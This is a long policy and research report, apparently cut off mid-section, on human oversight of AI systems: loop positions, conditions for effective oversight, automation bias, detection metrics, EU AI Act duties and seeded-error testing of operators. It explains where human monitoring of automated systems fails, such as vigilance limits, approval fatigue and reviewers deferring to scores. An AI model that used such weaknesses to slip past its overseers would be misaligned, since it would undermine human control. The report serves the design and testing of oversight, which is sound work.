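# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI: what it requires of operators, and how their readiness is tested

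## What "human in the loop" means

"Human in the loop" means that an automated system's output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. For example, a recruiter confirms a rejection proposed by screening software, or a programmer approves a command before an AI agent runs it. People also use the phrase loosely for almost any human presence near an AI system. The wider term is human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operations or effects. Governments and companies rely on this oversight to contain risks that remain after engineering and testing. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk, and vendors of AI agents build approval requests into their products. Below, "operator"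 refers to anyone who does this work, including reviewers, safety drivers, screeners and supervisors.

### Three traditions behind one phrase

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three lineages, and the person has a different job in each.

In aviation, the human's job is to prevent unintended harm. A pilot sets the autopilot, watches it and takes over when it fails. Much of what psychologists know about supervising machines comes from flight decks and industrial control rooms, where operators do similar work.

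In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human's job is to authorise an attack. A machine may find and track a target, and the dispute is over whether a person must give the command to fire.

In machine learning, the humans in the loop teach a model by labeling examples, or by rating and correcting its outputs, so that the next version does better. The model need not be in use while they do this, and nobody expects them to stop a particular output from reaching anyone.

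These meanings overlap in AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. A user who approves an agent's next action is guarding against harm and authorising the action, and may also be supplying training data. The distinction still matters when a company claims to have "humans in the loop", because those humans may be annotators who never see a live decision. The rest of this report is about people who oversee systems in actual use, so it does not use the term in its machine-learning sense.

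### In, on and out of the loop

If a bank's fraud-detection software flags a suspicious card payment and the payment waits until an employee releases or blocks it, the employee is in the loop. If the software blocks payments by itself while an employee monitors its decisions and can reverse them, the employee is on the loop. If the software blocks payments and nobody monitors its decisions, people are out of the loop.

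The positions differ in what happens when the person does nothing. In the loop, the payment waits, while on the loop, the system's decision stands. An operator who falls asleep therefore stops the work in the first case and lets every error through in the second.

The best-known statement of the three positions is in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). It sorts robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that fire by themselves under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that fire with no human input (out of the loop). A weapon in the second group can easily slip into the third, and the report counts as "fully autonomous" any weapon whose human supervision is so limited that the person is out of the loop in practice. According to the report, no such weapon existed yet, but commentators already doubted the human supervision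 of simpler, automatic defence systems such as the C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. A US Army publication said that a human operator certifies the target, which would put the operator in the loop. P. W. Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare quoted in the report, described an operator who is barely on the loop, with half a second to use a veto, and added that few were willing to challenge the machine.

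Official vocabulary does not help much. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the Pentagon's directive called an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and that its broader term "autonomous weapon system" covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a later version of that directive, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this standard does not by itself settle where the person stands. The person's position may also be changing. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine as revised in April 2026 envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human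 on the loop. A Pentagon official told the agency, however, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

### What has to be true of the operator

Whether a person can oversee a system effectively depends on more than their place in the loop. Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that an operator can do this effectively if and only if the operator has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. One of their examples, software that ranks university applicants, can show what goes wrong when each of these is missing. Suppose an admissions officer reviews the software's rankings.

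Causal power means that the operator can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The officer lacks it if she can click "override" but the admissions committee keeps using the original list. Sterz and colleagues call such an option a "pseudo-option", and a broken stop button is another example.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. An officer who sees only a score of 62, without the applicant's file, can override the score but has no grounds for doing so. Her knowledge must be sufficient for the purpose, but it need not be perfect.

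Self-control means that the operator can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task. By the three-hundredth file of the day, the officer may be reading words without taking them in. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. Because the job itself causes the inattention, hiring a more diligent operator would not solve the problem.

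An operator has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks, with due regard to everyone's interests. A racist officer who marks down applicants of colour whom the software ranked highly may meet all the other conditions and still do harm. Less dramatic failures are probably more common. If an officer must file a report for every override, she may let a doubtful ranking stand because she expects to have trouble explaining her decision. Accountability usually makes people more careful, but here it can weaken oversight.

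On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An operator whose stop button doesn't work is therefore not morally responsible for failing to halt the machine, even if halting it is part of the job. Sterz and colleagues warn that legal responsibility may differ. Operators seem to sense their lack of responsibility in such cases. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. The finding concerns what people felt and doesn't show how well they would have performed.

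Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different degrees of power and knowledge. They do not say how much is enough in a given setting, so someone else has to set the threshold for a test of operators. They also leave competence out of the definition. A competence here is something an operator must know or be able to do, stated so that it can be tested. Competent operators are more likely to understand the situation and use their powers well, but even a highly competent operator cannot stop a machine with a broken stop button. Testing the person alone, away from the equipment and normal working conditions, can therefore miss why oversight fails.

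### Three grades of success

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight as deliberate work by people to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Because the work must be deliberate, somebody has to assign the role, train the person for it and give them a place in the organisation. It is useful when a colleague happens to notice a mistake, but it doesn't count as oversight under this definition.

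The definition also allows for several people with different roles in overseeing the same system. For example, a radiologist corrects a single AI-generated report, a developer watches for a decline in accuracy over many reports, and a compliance officer can demand that the model be retrained. Most of the operators in the cases below, like the radiologist, deal with single outputs or events as they occur.

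Gaube and colleagues then separate three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last:

- Handover: the operator takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do.
- Error detection: the operator identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it.
- Synergy: the operator intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves sound ones alone, to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone.

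A safety driver who takes the wheel when the car's software disengages has achieved a handover. If the software keeps driving towards a cyclist without warning, she needs error detection. People who describe human and machine as complementary tend to mean synergy, but the evidence for it is thin. Sterz and colleagues report that critics of oversight find little proof that people and systems can reliably make better decisions together than apart. There are successes, including operators who caught automated errors, but remedies such as training and displaying confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. A promise that "a human will check" is hard to assess without knowing which grade it refers to.

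### Why the job is harder than it looks

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why capable people fail at this work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

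Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching automation may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. When an operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the situation is unusual and calls for more skill than average. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a sudden alarm allows no such preparation. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later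 generations would not have.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to hopeless, though it looks easier. She cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is used because it decides faster than a person and considers more factors, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge asked on what basis a person could judge even that when the computer is used because human judgment is inadequate.

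Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies. She also cautioned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. That warning is relevant to seeded errors, which are known errors that a tester places among an operator's cases to measure whether the operator catches them.

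The argument does not fully apply to every AI system. The half-hour limit applies to someone watching a quiet display, whereas a reviewer who has to decide every case at least has something to do. Loss of practice is a more general problem. Mitchell and colleagues see early signs of it among users of AI agents, including experienced developers who grow distant from the code they are supposed to review.

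Three terms from this line of research recur in all the cases. Situation awareness is knowing what the system is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge's operators came in early to gain roughly this knowledge. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or to miss what the system fails to report.

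Complacency and automation bias often occur together, but they are different faults. Suppose the bank's filter is wrong on one in every fifty payments it flags. An employee who stops opening the files because the last thirty flags were correct is complacent. An employee shows automation bias by opening the file, seeing good evidence that the customer is genuine and still blocking the payment because the score is high. Overlooking an obvious fraud because the filter did not flag it is also automation bias. Checking less is not always a fault, because, as Sterz and colleagues observe, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks when a system works reliably. Whether they check too little depends on how often the system fails, which operators seldom know.

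### Counting what an operator catches

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer has to spot occasional signs of trouble among mostly normal activity. Two rates measure how well an operator does this. The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the operator catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the operator rejects or flags. In the invented example below, an operator reviews 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong.

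| | Operator rejects | Operator accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's output is wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| System's output is correct | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The detection rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%.

Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because an operator who rejects everything scores 100% on both. Overall accuracy can't replace them. The operator in the table judged 88 of the 100 outputs correctly (7 rightly rejected and 81 rightly accepted), but a colleague who accepted all 100 without reading them would judge 90 correctly while missing all 10 faulty outputs.

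The table also shows how error detection can succeed while synergy fails. Suppose the decisions are yes-or-no, so that rejecting an output reverses it. The system alone would have made 10 mistakes. The operator misses 3 of those and introduces 9 new ones, for a total of 12. The oversight may still be worth having if the 7 errors she removed would have done more harm than the 9 she introduced. For that to be true, the average removed error must be more than about 1.3 times (9 divided by 7) as harmful as the average introduced one. A missed haemorrhage is easily that much worse than an unnecessary second look at a scan, but a wrongly granted loan might not be that much worse than a wrongly refused one.

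Real systems are often wrong far less than one time in ten. This makes the operator's task harder, because people miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). It also makes the operator's performance harder to measure. If 100 cases contain only one error, the observed detection rate can only be 0% or 100%.

### Present, trained and ready

An organisation that puts a person beside its AI system may call this human oversight, and in a minimal sense it is, but Mitchell and colleagues object that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable. The colleague who accepted all 100 outputs was present throughout, as is a user with approval fatigue, who has approved so many of an AI agent's prompts that she no longer reads them.

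Training is a better sign, but a certificate mostly records what the course covered. Bainbridge doubted that people who learn about a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, will understand or remember much of it. Practice with real system errors is more promising, and Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that it can help people recognise such errors later. Even so, completing a course does not show how many errors a particular person will catch during ordinary work, with a queue of cases waiting.

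Readiness is the demonstrated ability of a given operator to oversee a given system under the conditions of real use. The evidence for it is the operator's detection rate together with their false-alarm rate or, where the job is handover, whether they took control in time and what happened next. A readiness framework is a standard set of requirements for selecting, training, testing, authorising and retesting operators, or for rating a system's fitness for human use. Operators need retesting because their skills fade, as Bainbridge described, and because systems change. If the bank replaces its fraud filter in March, its employees' February results do not show that they can oversee the new filter.

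## The EU AI Act: what the law asks of the person who oversees

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and sets rules for AI systems sold or used in the European Union. Apart from outright bans, its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps decide who receives public benefits, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Two kinds of organisation carry most of the duties. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. (The Act has a legal term "operator" that covers both organisations. Here the word keeps its meaning of the person who oversees.)

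Three articles of the Act are relevant to the person who oversees a high-risk AI system. Article 14 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to oversee it, and Article 4 covers the AI literacy of staff in general.

### Six abilities

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The article's fourth paragraph lists the abilities that the system, as supplied, must give the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate". Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains the list in a non-binding guide for companies, using two invented systems as examples. One proposes insulin doses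 for patients with a chronic disease, and the other proposes how much public aid a family should receive.

Operators must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations. An official who reviews aid proposals might need to know that the software does badly with families whose income is irregular. She can learn this only from the provider, which is why AESIA refers to the Act's transparency duties in Article 13. She must also recognise when she is reviewing the file of such a family, and a list of limitations in a manual doesn't guarantee that she will.

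Operators must also be able to monitor the system and to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. Each aid proposal may look reasonable on its own even if the amounts proposed have drifted downwards over the last two hundred. An official who sees one file at a time cannot notice the drift unless the software shows her the totals or a colleague is assigned to watch them.

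A separate entry in the Act requires that operators be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. This requirement is odd, because someone can be aware of a bias and still not resist it. The official could define automation bias correctly in a quiz and still approve every proposal in the queue that afternoon. AESIA's guide goes further and recommends that operators face deliberate errors.

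The next ability is to interpret the output correctly with the tools available. If the insulin system displays "80%", the doctor must know whether the figure describes confidence in the dose, the quality of the blood reading or something else. AESIA recommends using language suited to each kind of user. It also recommends counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the result. For example, the software might show that a family would have qualified for aid if its income had been €100 a month lower.

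Operators must then be free to decide against the system. Article 14 covers the choice not to use it in a particular situation, and the power to disregard, override or reverse its output. The official disregards a proposal if she works out the amount from scratch, overrides it if she enters a different amount, and reverses it if she corrects a payment that has already gone out. Reversal is not always possible, since a doctor can't take back an injected dose. AESIA recommends approval before the fact for both of its example systems, and is wary of leaving high-risk uses to review afterwards, which it calls "human on the loop". (Its usage is narrower than the one adopted here, where a person on the loop may also step in while the system is acting.)

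Finally, operators must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. Turning a system off can be unsafe. A patient whose insulin pump stops still needs insulin, so someone must decide beforehand what the pump does after a stop and who takes over the dosing. The operator needs to know this too, or she may reasonably hesitate to stop the pump.

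The Act's list of six abilities covers most of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. Understanding, monitoring and interpretation amount to epistemic access, and the powers to override and stop amount to causal power. The list addresses self-control only through awareness of automation bias and does not mention fatigue, workload or boredom. It omits fitting intentions, so an official who wanted to deny aid to foreigners could have all six abilities.

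### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption is large because police and border guards are among the most likely users.

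In the previous section's invented example, the reviewer has a 70% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, so one reviewer would let 30% of the system's false matches through. Adding a second reviewer who makes mistakes independently would cut this to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), because both would have to miss the same false match. But both must also confirm each true match, so the share of true matches confirmed would fall from 90% to 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

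The calculation assumes that the two reviewers judge independently. If the second sees that the first has clicked "confirmed" and follows her, the figure for false matches rises back towards 30%. Article 14 partly guards against this by requiring the reviewers to verify matches "separately". Separate review doesn't help when the same resemblance misleads both reviewers, and look-alikes are the errors one would expect from a face-matching system.

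### The provider builds, the deployer appoints

Article 14 divides oversight measures into those the provider builds into the system and those the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. Oversight may rely on either kind or both, but the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider of aid software might build in an override function and an alert for unusual incomes, and identify a second review of every refusal as a measure for the welfare office to carry out.

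Article 26, *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, sets out the deployer's duties. Its second paragraph requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also use the system according to the provider's instructions, but they remain free to organise their own resources and activities when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. The German engineering association VDE lists two further duties from the same article that depend on someone noticing problems. Deployers must ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative, and they must suspend use when risks or malfunctions arise.

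Article 26(2) requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. Authority is the easiest to document, since a deployer can write a memo stating that reviewers may overrule the software. Attendance records can document training, and support might mean time, staff or a technician on call. Competence is difficult to establish because the Act does not define it or set a test or pass mark for it, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to test a particular operator on a particular system.

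Suppose one welfare office keeps its caseworkers' certificates from a half-day course on file, while another tests its caseworkers on proposals that contain known mistakes. Both offices can claim to have met Article 26(2), but only the second has evidence about which mistakes its caseworkers catch.

Such evidence is less likely to appear by itself because responsibility is divided between the provider and the deployer. The provider knows where the system tends to fail but may never meet the people who will oversee it. The deployer knows those people, their workload and their managers, but may have no examples of the system's typical errors to test them with.

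### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act. It weakened the literacy duty in Article 4 and postponed the date from which the high-risk rules apply, but did not change the text of Articles 14 and 26.

The original *EU AI Act* required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people who use AI on their behalf. Under the new article, they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. In the recitals, the legislators cite the burden on companies, especially smaller ones, and conclude that a strict duty did not suit every provider and deployer.

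The practical loss may be modest, because the old wording never defined "sufficient" and required companies to act only "to their best extent". Still, an inspector could ask whether staff knew enough, while the new wording suggests checking only whether the company did something to help them learn. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives, may restore some substance to the duty, since it must adopt recommendations that include common objectives for literacy. The Commission must also publish practical examples of compliance.

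The disclaimer applies only to Article 4, since its wording refers to "this obligation". A deployer can't use it to excuse an incompetent overseer of a high-risk system, because Article 26(2) still requires overseers to have the necessary competence.

The Act does not require this yet. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and biometric identification. That date is now 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. Until December 2027, the softened Article 4 is the only one of the three articles in force, though other law, such as the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, still applies.

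Systems already on the market will often be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after December, and neither the provider nor its customers take on the high-risk duties unless the design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

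The Omnibus also moved machinery into the group of products governed by sector legislation, to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must add the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to the machinery rules through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Article 26 is not among the provisions to be carried over. Makers of AI-driven machines will therefore have to design them for oversight, but the Act will not require the factories that use them to assign competent overseers, and workplace safety law will have to cover that duty. For products that stay directly under the Act, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit Article 14 where product law already gives equal protection.

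### The draft European standard

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is drafting technical standards for the Act at the Commission's request. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes how they are meant to fit together. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standards are voluntary, but few providers will want to prove their compliance another way.

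The standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft. Guidance written before 2026, such as AESIA's, tends to cite Part 1 of the series instead, because the committee first planned to cover logging, transparency and oversight together. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 1 now covers only logging. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. At that point, less than fourteen months will remain before the first high-risk duties apply, and the committee will still have to address the comments, which may change the text.

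According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British Standards Institution's page for the same draft, the document provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on human oversight. It is not specific to any sector and is primarily for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which in the Act's terms mostly means providers.

DIN sells the full draft from about €105 and publishes its table of contents for free. The headings show a more practical document than Article 14, with clauses on the time available to react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, overload, and reviewing who has been assigned to oversight. A reaction-time clause matters because it could expose oversight that cannot work in practice. If a system can do harm within two seconds and its operator needs eight to understand an alert,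 better training will not make her fast enough.

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Outside the clauses on biometric identification, it has no heading for approval of each output before it takes effect, although AESIA recommends such approval for high-risk decisions. Bainbridge thought continuous monitoring was the task people were least able to keep up.

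Two of the standard's headings directly concern readiness. The clause headed "Testing for automation bias" could become the first European requirement to measure that bias; Article 14 requires only awareness of it. The clause is less than a page long, so it can hardly specify a full method. Given the standard's audience, it seems more likely to cover how providers test their own designs than how deployers test their staff. The other heading, "Manual reviewer competency requirements", appears only in the part on remote biometric identification. For people who oversee other high-risk systems, the corresponding heading is "Training material for designated persons".

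DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) also lists a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, whose public enquiry ran until 16 February 2026. Its title suggests that it will offer recommendations rather than set requirements, so it could help a deployer design a test but would not oblige it to run one.

Commission guidelines may matter more to deployers than either standard. The amended Act directs the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the deployer's duty to assign competent people. The amended article sets no deadline for these guidelines, but it does set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps between the Act and product legislation.

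### Spain's forced errors

AESIA makes the most concrete proposal for testing operators. In its discussion of automation bias, it recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems. When the mode is on, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer analyses how people respond. This is a form of seeded error, which a later section covers in detail.

In the insulin example, the system uses abnormal blood values to propose a dose that does not suit the patient. To pass, the doctor must recognise the situation, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In the aid example, the proposed range does not match the family's income and needs, and the official must notice and correct this. Both tasks require the operator to supply the right answer as well as reject the wrong one, which makes guessing harder and brings the test closer to what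 the job requires.

AESIA allows the forced-error mode only in test environments, with data and cases like those of real use, because a forced error in live operation could cause a real one. Deployers would use the mode before the system goes live and in training. The restriction is sensible for insulin, but it means that operators may know they are being tested, at a quiet moment and with errors probably more frequent than in their ordinary work. A good result would show that they can recognise such errors when they are looking for them, but not that they do so on a busy working day.

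The guide also doesn't specify how many errors to include or set a pass mark. It has no instruction to count false alarms, so a doctor who changed every dose could still do well.

Other parts of the guide would help to fill these gaps. AESIA wants training to come with an evaluation that checks whether people have absorbed it. In the insulin example, it calls for particular attention whenever there is a new version of the model or the data. It also recommends that the system record both its proposal and the person's final decision. A deployer could use that log to see how often each operator departs from the system's advice. An operator who has agreed with the last 3,000 proposals may be complacent, or the proposals may all have been right. Forced errors are a way to find out, because the deployer knows in advance which outputs are wrong.

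### Assumptions that fail in practice

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data processing by the EU's own institutions, examined assumptions about how people work with machines. Such assumptions can be mistaken even in a law that lists the right abilities for overseers. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. This is stricter than Article 14, which is satisfied if the system enables people to oversee it. The EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation, so its definitions are not binding on those who apply the Act.

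The EDPS also rejects several assumptions about the machine. Designers cannot assume that a system will stay within the conditions they built it for. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. Nor can designers assume that a system will hand difficult cases to a person. The EDPS cites the symptom checker that Babylon Health, a British company, supplied for a National Health Service practice. In 2018, the health regulator raised concerns that the checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks and gave inappropriate advice. A system may not pass on a case that it fails to identify as unusual, so operators cannot just wait for an alert. The EDPS also argues that it is not enough for operators to know a system's limits, and that the system needs safeguards to keep it from working beyond them.

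Contrary to another assumption, a decision can remain automated in effect even when a person makes the final choice. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on whether to charge a suspect or offer rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the score. The EDPS recommends that deployers treat a system as if it were deciding alone when people rely heavily on its advice.

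The precaution is reasonable, but the Durham example is weaker evidence of automation bias than the EDPS suggests. Officers would also often follow an accurate tool, so showing bias would require knowing how often they followed the score when it was wrong. The EDPS has better evidence in a 2023 study of radiologists, who read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was incorrect, whatever their experience.

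The EDPS also doubts that operators have the authority their job descriptions give them. They may fear the consequences of overruling a system that later proves right, or may feel unqualified to challenge it. The EDPS cites the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020, which left about 40% of students with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. That failure occurred above the level of the individual reviewer, but the lesson also applies to operators under Article 26(2), whose written authority has little value if they are penalised for using it.

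Finally, the EDPS argues that putting people and machines together does not by itself produce synergy. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down when pilots did not expect it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS describes this as overreliance on automation, although by its own account pilots had come to distrust the software and struggled to override it with too little information and training. The case is more about the first and last abilities in Article 14, understanding the system and being able to stop it in time, than about overreliance.

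These examples show that a person can be formally in charge and still lack any one of these abilities, which is enough reason for a deployer to check for them. The examples can't be used to estimate how often oversight fails, because they are all failures chosen to illustrate a point.

### The American comparison

Two American documents are less specific than the Act about what operators must be able to do, but come closer to requiring that someone assess those operators. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary. Its item MAP 3.4 calls on organisations to define, assess and document processes for the proficiency of operators and practitioners, and mentions relevant technical standards and certifications.

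The White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It binds federal agencies but not private companies, and covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that the people who operate these systems are adequately trained and assessed, so that they can interpret the output and manage the risks.

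Neither document sets a level of performance. An agency could meet the memorandum's requirement with a multiple-choice quiz at the end of an online course. An auditor can still ask to see the "assessment" that the memorandum requires, and Article 26(2) has no equivalent requirement.

### Could a general law have said more?

Critics can fairly object that the Act requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence but never defines it. A deployer can be penalised for breaching Article 26(2), yet neither the deployer nor an inspector can be sure what counts as compliance. A family that lost its aid because a reviewer missed an error would struggle to show that the reviewer lacked the necessary competence.

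The usual reply is that a general law has to leave examinations and acceptable miss rates to sector standards. The Act covers AI used for insulin dosing, loan applications and face recognition, and no single examination could suit them all. A miss rate acceptable for one would be unacceptable for another, and any figure written into the law in 2024 would have become outdated as the systems changed. Article 14 itself requires oversight measures to match the risks and the context of use.

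This reply is right about the figures, but it does not explain why the Act contains no duty to measure. The legislators could have required each deployer to state what its operators need to catch, test them on it, keep the results and repeat the test when the system changes, and let each sector set the numbers. The reply also assumes that sector standards will come, but the draft European standard is, by its own description, not specific to any sector. The draft mainly addresses providers, and its only heading on reviewers' competence concerns biometric identification.

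A better argument for the legislators' restraint is cost. A small lender with two reviewers would have to find or buy suitable test cases, take both people off their work and interpret results from a small sample. The Omnibus softened Article 4 because of the same concern for small companies. But the cost would fall sharply if providers had to supply the test cases, since they already know how their systems fail, and a forced error mode of the kind AESIA describes would provide most of what they need. The Commission could recommend this in its guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 without amending the Act.

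## Recruiters, lenders and managers who review automated decisions about people

A recruiter who reviews an automated shortlist, or a loan officer who reviews an automated refusal, has to judge both whether the software is right about the applicant and whether its reasons are lawful. These judgments can conflict, because an applicant's nationality may help predict repayment and still be an unlawful ground for refusing a loan.

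These operators also get little feedback. A loan officer eventually learns whether the customers she accepted repaid, but not whether the people she refused would have. If the software rejects a good applicant and the loan officer agrees, nothing that happens later reveals the mistake.

### When a review counts in law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for example when a contract requires such a decision, but the company must then usually let the person ask for human intervention. A company that has a person review every decision can argue that Article 22 does not apply, but the strength of that argument depends heavily on what counts as human involvement.

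*Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, gives the usual test, that the reviewer must be "authorized and competent to change the decision". This resembles the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require, and neither test sets a threshold for passing.

The German agency Schufa calculates credit scores that banks use to decide on loans. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, so a bank cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee sign the refusal.

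The United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, defines a solely automated decision in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The Act also narrows the restriction on solely automated decisions, which now applies mainly to those that use sensitive data such as health records. For other significant solely automated decisions, companies must offer safeguards that include human intervention on request.

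The EDPS would also look at the reviewer's reasons. It treats a decision as automated in effect if she accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. This standard is sensible but hard to enforce, because a log records that the reviewer agreed with the software, but not why.

### The Uber drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to people who had lost their work. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), Uber had told several drivers that it was deactivating their accounts because they had committed fraud in breach of its terms. The drivers lost significant income, and Uber had no personal contact with them. They asked Uber for information about their data and how it had reached the decisions.

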